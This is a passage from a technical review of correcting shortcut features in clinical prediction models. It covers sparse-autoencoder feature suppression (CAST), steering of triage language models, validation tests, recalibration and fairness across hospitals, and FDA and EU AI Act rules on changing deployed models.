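Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs three times and counted a feature as recurring if its similarity was above 0.7. At the input, 42% of features recurred, but at layer 6, where features are broader and more interesting to clinicians, only 21% did. The researchers therefore advise treating individual features as illustrations.

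Duan and Qiu's results help to explain why. In ECGs from the MIMIC-IV hospital, features matched between runs had an average similarity of 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the model. But as a group, the features covered much the same part of the activations in each run, with an overlap of 0.70 to 0.78. By the usual formula, two random groups of that size would overlap by about a third. The runs seem to have divided similar information into different features.

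Yeo and colleagues report a higher average similarity (0.72) across repeated training runs, and a 77% overlap in the variables that the features used. Tying each feature to a few variables probably helps, since it leaves the SAE fewer ways to divide the information. The three studies used different models and matching rules, so their figures are not directly comparable.

A developer who suppresses features should train the SAE at least twice, name and suppress the features separately each time, and compare the corrected models' predictions. If the predictions differ for many patients, the correction depends on chance.

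### CAST, step by step

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) used an SAE to correct models that read hospital discharge notes and predict whether the patient will die within 30 days of discharge. They call their method Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST). They used 49,832 MIMIC-IV notes, about 1,830 of them for patients who died, and two language models already trained on medical text: ClinicalBERT, which reads up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and Clinical-Longformer, which reads up to 4,096.

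1. **Train the SAE.** The researchers ran 200,000 notes through the frozen language model and trained an SAE on about 410 million token activations from one layer. The main version has 8,192 features, with 64 active per token.

2. **Name the features.** The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly. It described the feature, put it in one of seven categories and judged whether it was related to mortality. For diagnoses it also chose a code from the International Classification of Diseases, but only from a list that a database search had returned, so it could not invent one.

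3. **Require three matching answers.** The researchers repeated the naming three times. They suppressed a feature only if every run called it an artifact of formatting or of de-identification, the removal of names and dates, and judged it unrelated to mortality. About half of the features that at least one run called artifacts met this rule.

4. **Subtract the artifacts.** The edited activation is h′ = h − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, where the sum covers only the suppressed features.

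5. **Fine-tune the later layers.** The layers up to the SAE stay frozen. The later layers learn to predict death from the edited activations, and the subtraction stays in place when the finished model makes predictions.

6. **Calculate attributions.** Each feature's score is its strength multiplied by the sensitivity of the prediction to its direction, added up over all tokens in the note: Aⱼ = Σₜ zₜⱼ(∇ₜs · dⱼ), where s is the model's output in log odds. A positive score means that the feature raised the predicted risk.

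In the earlier example, subtracting the template feature changes (4.3, 1.9) to (3.1, 0.3). The disease feature keeps its full strength of 3, and the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct also remains. An SAE can avoid the damage that projection does to overlapping signals, but only if the encoder divides the activation correctly between the two features.

Keeping the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't explain also matters. Sainsbury and colleagues used the same form of edit and found that replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction produced about 86 times as much noise.

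The three-run rule guards against answers that vary by chance, but not against mistakes the naming model makes consistently. The model received the same ten passages in each run, and no clinician checked its answers. It also classified 71% to 80% of all features as related to mortality, which suggests it applied the term broadly and may have protected some artifacts from suppression.

The attributions are better at ranking features than at measuring their effects. On 30 notes, Mu and Chen compared each feature's attribution with the change in the prediction when they removed that feature. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.976, but the attributions were off by 38% on average.

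### Whether CAST improved the predictions

Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers and with a simpler correction that deletes the artifacts from the text before fine-tuning. The table gives AUROCs for the main type of SAE.

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artifacts deleted from text | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
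| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

CAST raised the AUROC in three of the four settings and lowered it slightly in the fourth. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, deleting the artifacts from the text, which requires no SAE, did almost as well. Deleting them lowered the AUROC in the other three settings, so it was not a reliable substitute for CAST.

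The three gains were statistically significant, but the test accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled. Every result comes from a single training run, and other training choices changed the scores by similar amounts. ClinicalBERT fine-tuned from layer 4 upwards reached 0.842 without suppression, compared with 0.825 from layer 8. The effect of deleting artifacts ranged from a gain of 0.023 to a loss of 0.019. Several runs per setting would show how much of CAST's gain is due to chance.

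Another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives more weight to how well a model picks out rare cases such as these deaths. It did not improve significantly in any setting.

Predicted risks also remained far too high. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, they differed from the observed frequencies by 21.5 percentage points on average, although only 3.6% of the patients died. Ordinary fine-tuning was about as bad, at 22.5 points. The likely cause is the training loss, which weights each death about 27 times as heavily as each survival. Both models would need recalibration before doctors could use their predicted risks.

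In a further experiment, suppressing artifact features in ClinicalBERT improved its predictions, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. This supports the choice of features, but the researchers did not try suppressing an equal number of randomly chosen features, so it is unclear whether removing almost any unimportant feature would help.

The main gap is that Mu and Chen used data from only one hospital, although they developed CAST because models that rely on note formats can fail when those formats change. They also tested it on MIMIC-III, which holds earlier records from the same hospital. On those records, CAST raised ClinicalBERT's AUROC at layer 11 from 0.826 to 0.842 and lowered Clinical-Longformer's at layer 8 from 0.850 to 0.843. However, the SAE's training data included MIMIC-III notes. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV also share some patients, so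 Yeo and colleagues used only MIMIC-IV admissions from 2014 onwards when they tested a model trained on MIMIC-III. Mu and Chen report no such restriction, and they do not present MIMIC-III as a test of changed conditions.

### What CAST removed and what it left

The suppressed features responded to line breaks, semicolons, tick boxes such as "(x) yes" and the placeholders that replace names and dates in research data. The placeholders are clear shortcuts. A hospital's own notes contain the real names and dates, so a model that relied on the placeholders would lose that information once it was in use.

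The rule covers only formatting and de-identification, so features reflecting clinicians' decisions were never candidates for suppression. Palliative care, one such decision, remained among the strongest predictors of death. That signal may be acceptable in some uses, but a hospital that wants a model based on physiology would need a different rule. The language model could apply one, for example by flagging features that respond to orders, referrals or treatment limits. Clinicians would have to check the result, because many features mix these decisions with signs of disease.

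Some artifacts also seem to have gone undetected. The main results describe one of the features that most raised ClinicalBERT's predicted risk as an exacerbation of chronic lung disease. The appendix describes the same feature as worsening symptoms and gives the example passage "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, drainage". This looks like standard discharge advice on when to call a doctor, which gives little information about the patient's lungs. Another feature, which lowered the predicted risk, responds to the heading "major surgical or invasive procedure", but the language model named it after the presence or absence of surgery.

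The feature for a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds has the largest positive score in the appendix. It is odd that a normal finding would raise the risk of death. Doctors may use that phrase more often for certain patients, or the feature may also respond to something else.

A clinician could have caught these cases by reading a few passages for each of the 20 or so features with the largest attributions. Mu and Chen recommend focusing expert review this way. The review should cover features with plausible medical names as well as those already marked as artifacts.

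### Steering a triage model

CAST edits activations and then retrains the layers that use them. Steering also edits activations, but only while the model is making a prediction, so its weights stay the same. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested four approaches to steering on language models that read messages from or about patients and decide whether the patient needs urgent attention.

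The 400 test cases contained 144 hazards, such as drug interactions and allergic reactions. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Steerling-8B, a model that passes its calculations through 33,732 named concepts, detected 51 of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, detected 65.

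The researchers also trained a linear probe to recognise hazards from Qwen's activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.982. They concluded that the model encoded nearly all the information it needed but often didn't use it, and they tried to correct the cases where it missed a hazard.

The first approach changed 20 concepts in Steerling for each case. The best fixed setting switched hazard concepts off, although one would expect switching them on to help. The second approach trained an SAE on layer 14 of Qwen, found features that were more active in hazards, and set the top 20 to their average strength in correctly detected hazards.

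The third approach used the logit lens, which translates each layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Words such as "ambulance" never ranked near the top, but their ranks differed most between detected and missed hazards at layer 22. The researchers then shifted that layer's activations in the direction from the average missed hazard to the average detected one, which they call activation patching. The fourth approach added a direction calculated the same way at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

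| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
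| Qwen: layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases. They probably reflect disturbance more than correction, since random concepts did at least as well. Without that comparison, the 17 corrected hazards might have looked like modest progress. If the model had drawn a new answer for each hazard, with the same 36% chance of detecting it, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 detections, which is close to the result for random concepts.

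The strongest edit at layer 23 gave the best result but left three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction corrected three misses but lost nine detections, so the effect at strength 10 probably doesn't come only from disturbing the model. However, the researchers calculated the edit's direction from the same hazards they tested it on, which may make the result look better than it is.

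A more serious problem is that the paper does not report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases. An edit that makes the model recommend urgent care more often will correct some missed hazards and lose few detections, even if the model becomes no better at telling hazards from harmless messages. Lowering an alarm threshold could have a similar effect.

### What the triage study shows about correction

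The study gives good reason to doubt that finding information inside a model is enough to change how the model uses it. It is weaker evidence about whether SAEs can remove a proxy. Basu and colleagues tried to make a model act on hazards it had missed, which requires the later layers to respond to a stronger signal. Removing a proxy only requires keeping the signal from reaching those layers, so it could work even where strengthening a signal fails.

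Their SAE was also a weak example of the method. They trained it on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, whereas CAST used over 6,000 times as many. About 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, compared with 64 of 8,192 in CAST, so changing 20 features altered only a small part of each activation. The edit may have been too small to matter, since changing random features or doubling the edit's strength also had no effect on the detections. The researchers suggest instead that later layers compensated for the edit. A larger and sparser SAE might do better.

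The gap between what the model encoded and how it responded may also be smaller than it appears. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in physician-written cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of 0.83, much as a rule based on the hospital alone scored well in the pneumonia data. The actual probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so wording alone may explain much of its success. Its AUROC within each type of text would be more informative.

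The count of missed hazards depends on how the researchers scored the answers. Their program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" but did not recognize advice such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. With a refined version of the program, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. Some of the misses that steering failed to correct may therefore have already been adequate answers.

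Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This avoids steering the model, but the hospital would first need to test the probe on real messages. The study had only 12 real hazards, too few to show whether the monitor would work.

Sainsbury and colleagues tried to weaken a specific association by suppressing SAE features. Warfarin slows blood clotting, which raises a laboratory value called the INR, and FlatASCEND partly reproduces this effect. The researchers suppressed features linked to a high INR in four experiments. In three experiments, the effect on the association was 1.8 to 3.1 times the average effect of suppressing random features, but all four effects fell within the range that random features produced. The researchers' SAEs were much sparser than the one in the triage study, so a sparse dictionary alone does not guarantee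 control.

### Steering against fine-tuning

Steering needs no outcome labels once the developer has chosen the features, and a hospital can switch it off. But, like projection, it can't make the later layers give more weight to the disease, which fine-tuning after the subtraction can do.

The closest comparison is a baseline in the CAST study that subtracts the same artifact features but keeps the language model frozen and trains only a simple classifier on the result. Its AUROC was 0.002 to 0.030 lower than CAST's across the four settings. Retraining the later layers may explain the difference, but the two methods also combine the parts of a long note differently.

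During fine-tuning, unlike steering, the later layers can learn to recover a signal that the SAE only partly removes. Suppose a template adds 2.5 units to an activation and the SAE detects and removes only 2. The remaining 0.5 still marks every note with that template. Steering leaves the template with a fifth of its original influence, but during fine-tuning the later layers can give the remainder five times the weight and recover the whole signal, because doing so lowers the loss. They can also learn to use features that carry the template but that the naming model did not mark as artifacts.

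A developer can check for this by training a classifier to predict the template from the edited activations. If the classifier succeeds, the signal is still available, and the developer can then vary only the template in some notes to see whether the fine-tuned model's predictions change. Neither CAST nor the triage study compares steering and fine-tuning on the same proxy. A fair comparison would suppress the same features in the same model with and without fine-tuning, and repeat both with random features.

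Deleting artifacts that a program can find in the text, such as placeholders, and then retraining takes less work than using an SAE and is easier to verify, so it is worth trying first. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which formatting habits the model has learned, or when the pattern is too varied to delete with a search. Even then, it may be most dependable for listing candidates for clinicians to review.

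## Testing a corrected model and putting it into use

Testing the original and corrected models on the same patients shows what the correction changed. Neither model should have been trained on data from these patients, and the developer should not have used that data to choose the correction's settings. It also helps to write down in advance what would count as failure, because a developer who has spent months on a correction will be tempted to excuse a poor result.

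### Six tests and what failure looks like

The tests start with the proxy the developer tried to remove, then extend to other proxies, groups and hospitals. The tests below are for a model that relied on chest drains to detect pneumothorax.

1. Compare the models on patients in whom proxy and disease disagree. These are patients with an untreated pneumothorax and patients who have a drain for another reason. A useful measure is how often the model ranks an untreated pneumothorax above a drain without pneumothorax. A model that relies heavily on drains will do so less than half the time. The correction has failed if this figure hardly changes, or if the model finds more untreated cases only because it now raises more alarms for everyone. With 50 untreated patients, a detection rate of 70% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so a small gain may be luck.

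2. Insert or remove the proxy and leave everything else alone. The developer erases the drain from some X-rays and adds one to others. Failure means that the prediction still moves nearly as far as it did before the correction. The skin-lesion classifier of Xiang and colleagues failed in this way, since an inserted colour patch still changed most of its diagnoses after filtering.

3. Repeat the correction with random edits of the same size. If random edits improve the results as much as the real one, the correction has only disturbed the model, as happened with the random concepts in the triage study. The sizes have to match. In a layer with 384 numbers, the part of an activation that lies along a random direction is typically about a twentieth of its length (1/√384), so removing it changes very little. The developer should scale each random edit until it moves the activations as far as the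 real edit does. Out of 99 random edits and the real one, the real one should rank among the best five.

4. Search for a second proxy that has replaced the first. The developer repeats the original search on the corrected model, then compares its predictions for patients with and without each suspect signal. Suppose that, among patients without pneumothorax, a drain used to raise the average predicted risk by 40 percentage points and a portable scanner by 5. If the figures after the correction are 4 and 22, the model has probably exchanged one proxy for another.

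5. Check calibration in each subgroup, including patients with and without the proxy. Overall agreement can hide opposite errors, for example if the model predicts too much risk for patients with a drain and too little for those without one.

6. Test both models on data from another hospital, or from the same hospital after a change of protocol. A protocol change is especially informative because the patients and machines stay much the same while the meaning of the proxy changes. The correction has failed if the corrected model loses as much performance as the original.

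The original model is needed in the last test because most models do somewhat worse at a new hospital. *Clinical AI in Radiology* cites a review of 83 studies in which almost half of the externally tested models lost at least a moderate amount of accuracy. Some of these losses may come from differences between patients. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that a change in the mix of patients affects AUROC and calibration differently, and that the effects also differ between diagnosis and prognosis. A drop in performance at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the developer can compare it with another model's drop on the same patients.

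### Why the AUROC may rightly fall

If a proxy carries information that the other inputs lack, removing it should lower the AUROC on familiar data. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors order lactate for nearly everyone with abnormal vital signs. A model that uses both vital signs and orders can predict the observed sepsis rate in each of the four groups: 50% for patients with abnormal vital signs and an order, 25% for those with only one of the two, and 1.9% for those with neither. A perfectly corrected model would use only the vital signs.

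| | Vital signs and orders | Vital signs only |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC under current practice | 0.875 | 0.85 |
| AUROC once everyone gets the test | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average predicted risk once everyone gets the test (10% have sepsis) | 29% | 10% |

The corrected model's AUROC is currently 0.025 lower than the original model's. When the hospital starts testing everyone, the original model loses this advantage and predicts almost three times the actual rate of sepsis.

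A fall in AUROC can also mean that the correction has damaged the disease signal. To check for this, the developer can calculate the AUROC separately for patients with and without the proxy, since the proxy can't help rank patients within either group. In the example, both models have an AUROC of 0.55 among patients with an order and 0.62 among those without one, so the correction removed only the information from the orders. If these figures had fallen too, the model would have lost information about the patients' physiology.

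### How recalibration can hide a proxy

A hospital that saw an average prediction of 29% and a sepsis rate of 10% would probably recalibrate the model. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "reflexive recalibration" for any mathematical adjustment made in response to miscalibration without considering its cause. The usual adjustment changes the intercept, which adds the same amount to every patient's log odds. A fuller one also multiplies the log odds by a constant, the slope. The table shows what each adjustment would do to the original model once everyone gets a lactate test.

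| | Abnormal vital signs | Normal vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| True share with sepsis | 47% | 2.4% |
| Original model | 50% | 25% |
| Intercept adjusted | 20% | 7.9% |
| Intercept and slope adjusted | 47% | 2.4% |

Adjusting the intercept makes the average prediction correct but still predicts less than half the true risk for the sickest patients. Adjusting the slope as well makes every prediction correct, so the hospital would have no further reason to suspect the model, even though it still uses the orders. If the hospital went back to selective testing, the adjusted model would predict a 2.4% risk for a patient with abnormal vital signs and no order, when the true risk is 25%. The original model would have predicted that patient's risk correctly.

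Real miscalibration often has a cause of this kind. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a model that overestimated the risk of delirium in intensive care units in several countries. Differences in admission policies and sedation could explain the error. They also imagine a model for cancer recurrence that is miscalibrated at a second hospital because its pathologists grade tumours differently. If that hospital is about to adopt the first hospital's grading, the original model will soon be better than the recalibrated one, even for the patients whose data the hospital used for recalibration.

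Swaminathan and colleagues don't object to recalibration once someone has looked for the cause of the error. After reweighting or last-layer retraining on balanced groups, the developer knows the cause, so it is appropriate to recalibrate the model to the real frequency of the disease. If the cause is unknown, the developer should first check whether the proxy has become more or less common and whether the error is concentrated among patients with the proxy.

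### Fairness that did not transfer to new hospitals

The largest test of whether corrections still work when a model moves to another hospital concerns demographic shortcuts. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied lactate orders) trained networks on 70% of a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. The networks detected fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart or the absence of any finding. The researchers corrected for age, sex, race, or sex and race together. They compared ordinary training with two methods that rebalance groups, two adversarial methods that remove group information from the activations, and one that averages the network's weights during training. They used 12 settings and three random starts for each combination of detection task, demographic correction and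 training method, which produced 3,456 models.

Unfairness here means the difference between groups in the share of ill patients whom the model missed. A model that predicts "no finding" misses ill patients when it calls them healthy. After ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 reached 30 percentage points. Gaps were larger in models whose activations more strongly encoded a demographic attribute such as age or sex. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" models and 0.59 for sex in the pneumothorax models.

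The corrections worked on other Boston patients. Ordinarily trained models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 points between the age groups, and some corrected models closed it with a similar AUROC. The same pattern appeared in photographs of skin and of the retina. But among the "no finding" models, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85 for age). This conflict is partly mathematical. If a disease is more common in old people, a calibrated model predicts higher risks for them on average, so a single alarm threshold tends to catch a larger share of the ill old patients than of the ill young ones. Equalising the error rates then requires moving some predictions away from the true risks.

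Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high one elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the fairness gap between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap elsewhere. For pneumothorax, the correlation was −0.50 when patients were grouped by both sex and race, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of finding and patient attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

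A short calculation explains how this can happen:

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

A correction that uses only the old hospital's data can close the gap between groups there, but it can't directly control how much each group's error rate changes at a new hospital. For example, a "no finding" model trained in California wrongly labelled ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

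The researchers also asked how a developer who has only the old hospital's data should choose between models. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, finding and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps on the external data than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the old hospital. Among the training methods, an adversarial one did best. The reported p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which 42 comparisons can't produce. They seem to come from the 1,000 resamples of the data, so they are a poor measure of how dependable the advantage is. The 42 combinations also share datasets, so they are not independent.

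This advice seems to conflict with the experiments of Brown and colleagues, in which encoding was a poor measure of how much a model relied on age. Weak encoding is probably best used to choose among models that have passed the other tests, and it can't replace a test at the hospital that will use the model. In MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, also advises hospitals to evaluate outside models on their own data, because a developer's assurances of fairness may not hold for their patients.

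### Accurate predictions that make care worse

A model can pass all six tests and still harm patients, because the tests check its predictions and not the treatment decisions based on them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the better prognosis. Fast-growing tumours carry a worse prognosis but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

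The researchers give no figures for this example, so suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy doesn't lengthen the lives of those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumours | Treated, 40 survive | Untreated, 20 survive |
| Slow-growing tumours | Treated, 70 survive | Treated, 70 survive |
| AUROC for survival | 0.65 | 0.75 |

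Twenty more patients die within six months, and these deaths raise the AUROC by making the two groups easier to tell apart. Removing proxies would not have prevented this, because tumour growth is part of the patient's physiological state.

Calibration does give a warning here. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% now survive. If the hospital reflexively recalibrated the model, the prediction would become 20% and the warning would disappear. However, good calibration after release is no proof of benefit either. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after release only if, for every kind of patient x,

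new treatment for x = old treatment for x, or P(survival | x, treated) = P(survival | x, untreated)

In other words, the model has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

The reverse of the radiotherapy example can also happen. If a warning leads doctors to treat high-risk patients who previously went untreated, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUROC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUROC fell would then lose a useful tool. The proofs about AUROC assume a single yes-or-no feature, an old policy of treating everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients, so they show that these effects are possible but not how common they are.

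For this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some caregivers but not others and compares their patients' outcomes. The CONCERN trial had this design but tested a model that deliberately uses nurses' behaviour. The prospective study of Epic's revised sepsis model measured how good the predictions were, not whether patients lived longer. Mu and Chen, Dreyer and colleagues, and Delzer and Bender tested their corrections on stored data. None of these studies shows that removing a proxy improves patients' outcomes.

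A trial to test whether the correction helps patients would compare the original model, the corrected model and usual care. It would have to be large, because the difference in outcomes between the two models is likely to be smaller than the difference between using a model and not using one.

### Releasing the corrected model

Before staff see the corrected model's predictions, the hospital can run it silently on current patients for a few weeks or months. This reveals faults that don't appear in stored data, such as laboratory results that reach the model an hour late, and shows how many alarms the model would raise. If the original model is already in use, its alarms will affect the orders and treatments that the corrected model receives as input. A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to the corrected model, so a low alarm rate and a good score justify starting a trial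 with patients but can't replace one.

The hospital needs to record which version of the model made each prediction. For a corrected model, the version includes the network's weights, the concept direction or list of suppressed features, the layer where the edit applies, the alarm threshold and any recalibration. These parts depend on each other. For example, if a supplier updates the early layers, a concept direction computed from the old activations may no longer represent the chest drain. The developer should then recompute the direction and repeat the tests. The hospital should keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.

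Monitoring should begin with the proxy. In the lactate example, the hospital would track how many patients get the test and how common sepsis is among tested and untested patients. A change in these figures is a reason to test the model again, even if its AUROC is steady. The hospital should also track calibration in each subgroup, as well as patients' treatments and outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's release provides weaker evidence than a trial, because other policies may change at the same time.

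### What regulators require when a model changes

In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to correct a model already on the market may need to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan can avoid this. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance for devices that use AI, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can later make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

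A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is most useful for corrections that a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining when a hospital changes its testing protocol. It may not cover the correction if somebody discovers an unexpected proxy after release. The six tests, with their limits for failure, could form part of the plan's validation methods. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI devices had no such plan in a study of devices from 2023 to 2025. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists broader guidance for all medical devices among the FDA's priorities for 2026.

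The European Union's AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk and adds to the duties in the existing device regulations, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these added duties by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems on the market before that date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

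This rule could discourage late corrections. A manufacturer that corrects a shortcut in an older model in 2029 might bring the model under the new duties if the correction counts as a significant change of design. Changing an alarm threshold seems less likely to count than retraining the whole network, but the boundary is uncertain.

Another part of the Omnibus may make corrections easier to test. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations that use AI systems can now process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, if strictly necessary. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this right. A hospital could use it to check a corrected model's calibration by ethnicity, but would still have to comply with data protection law.
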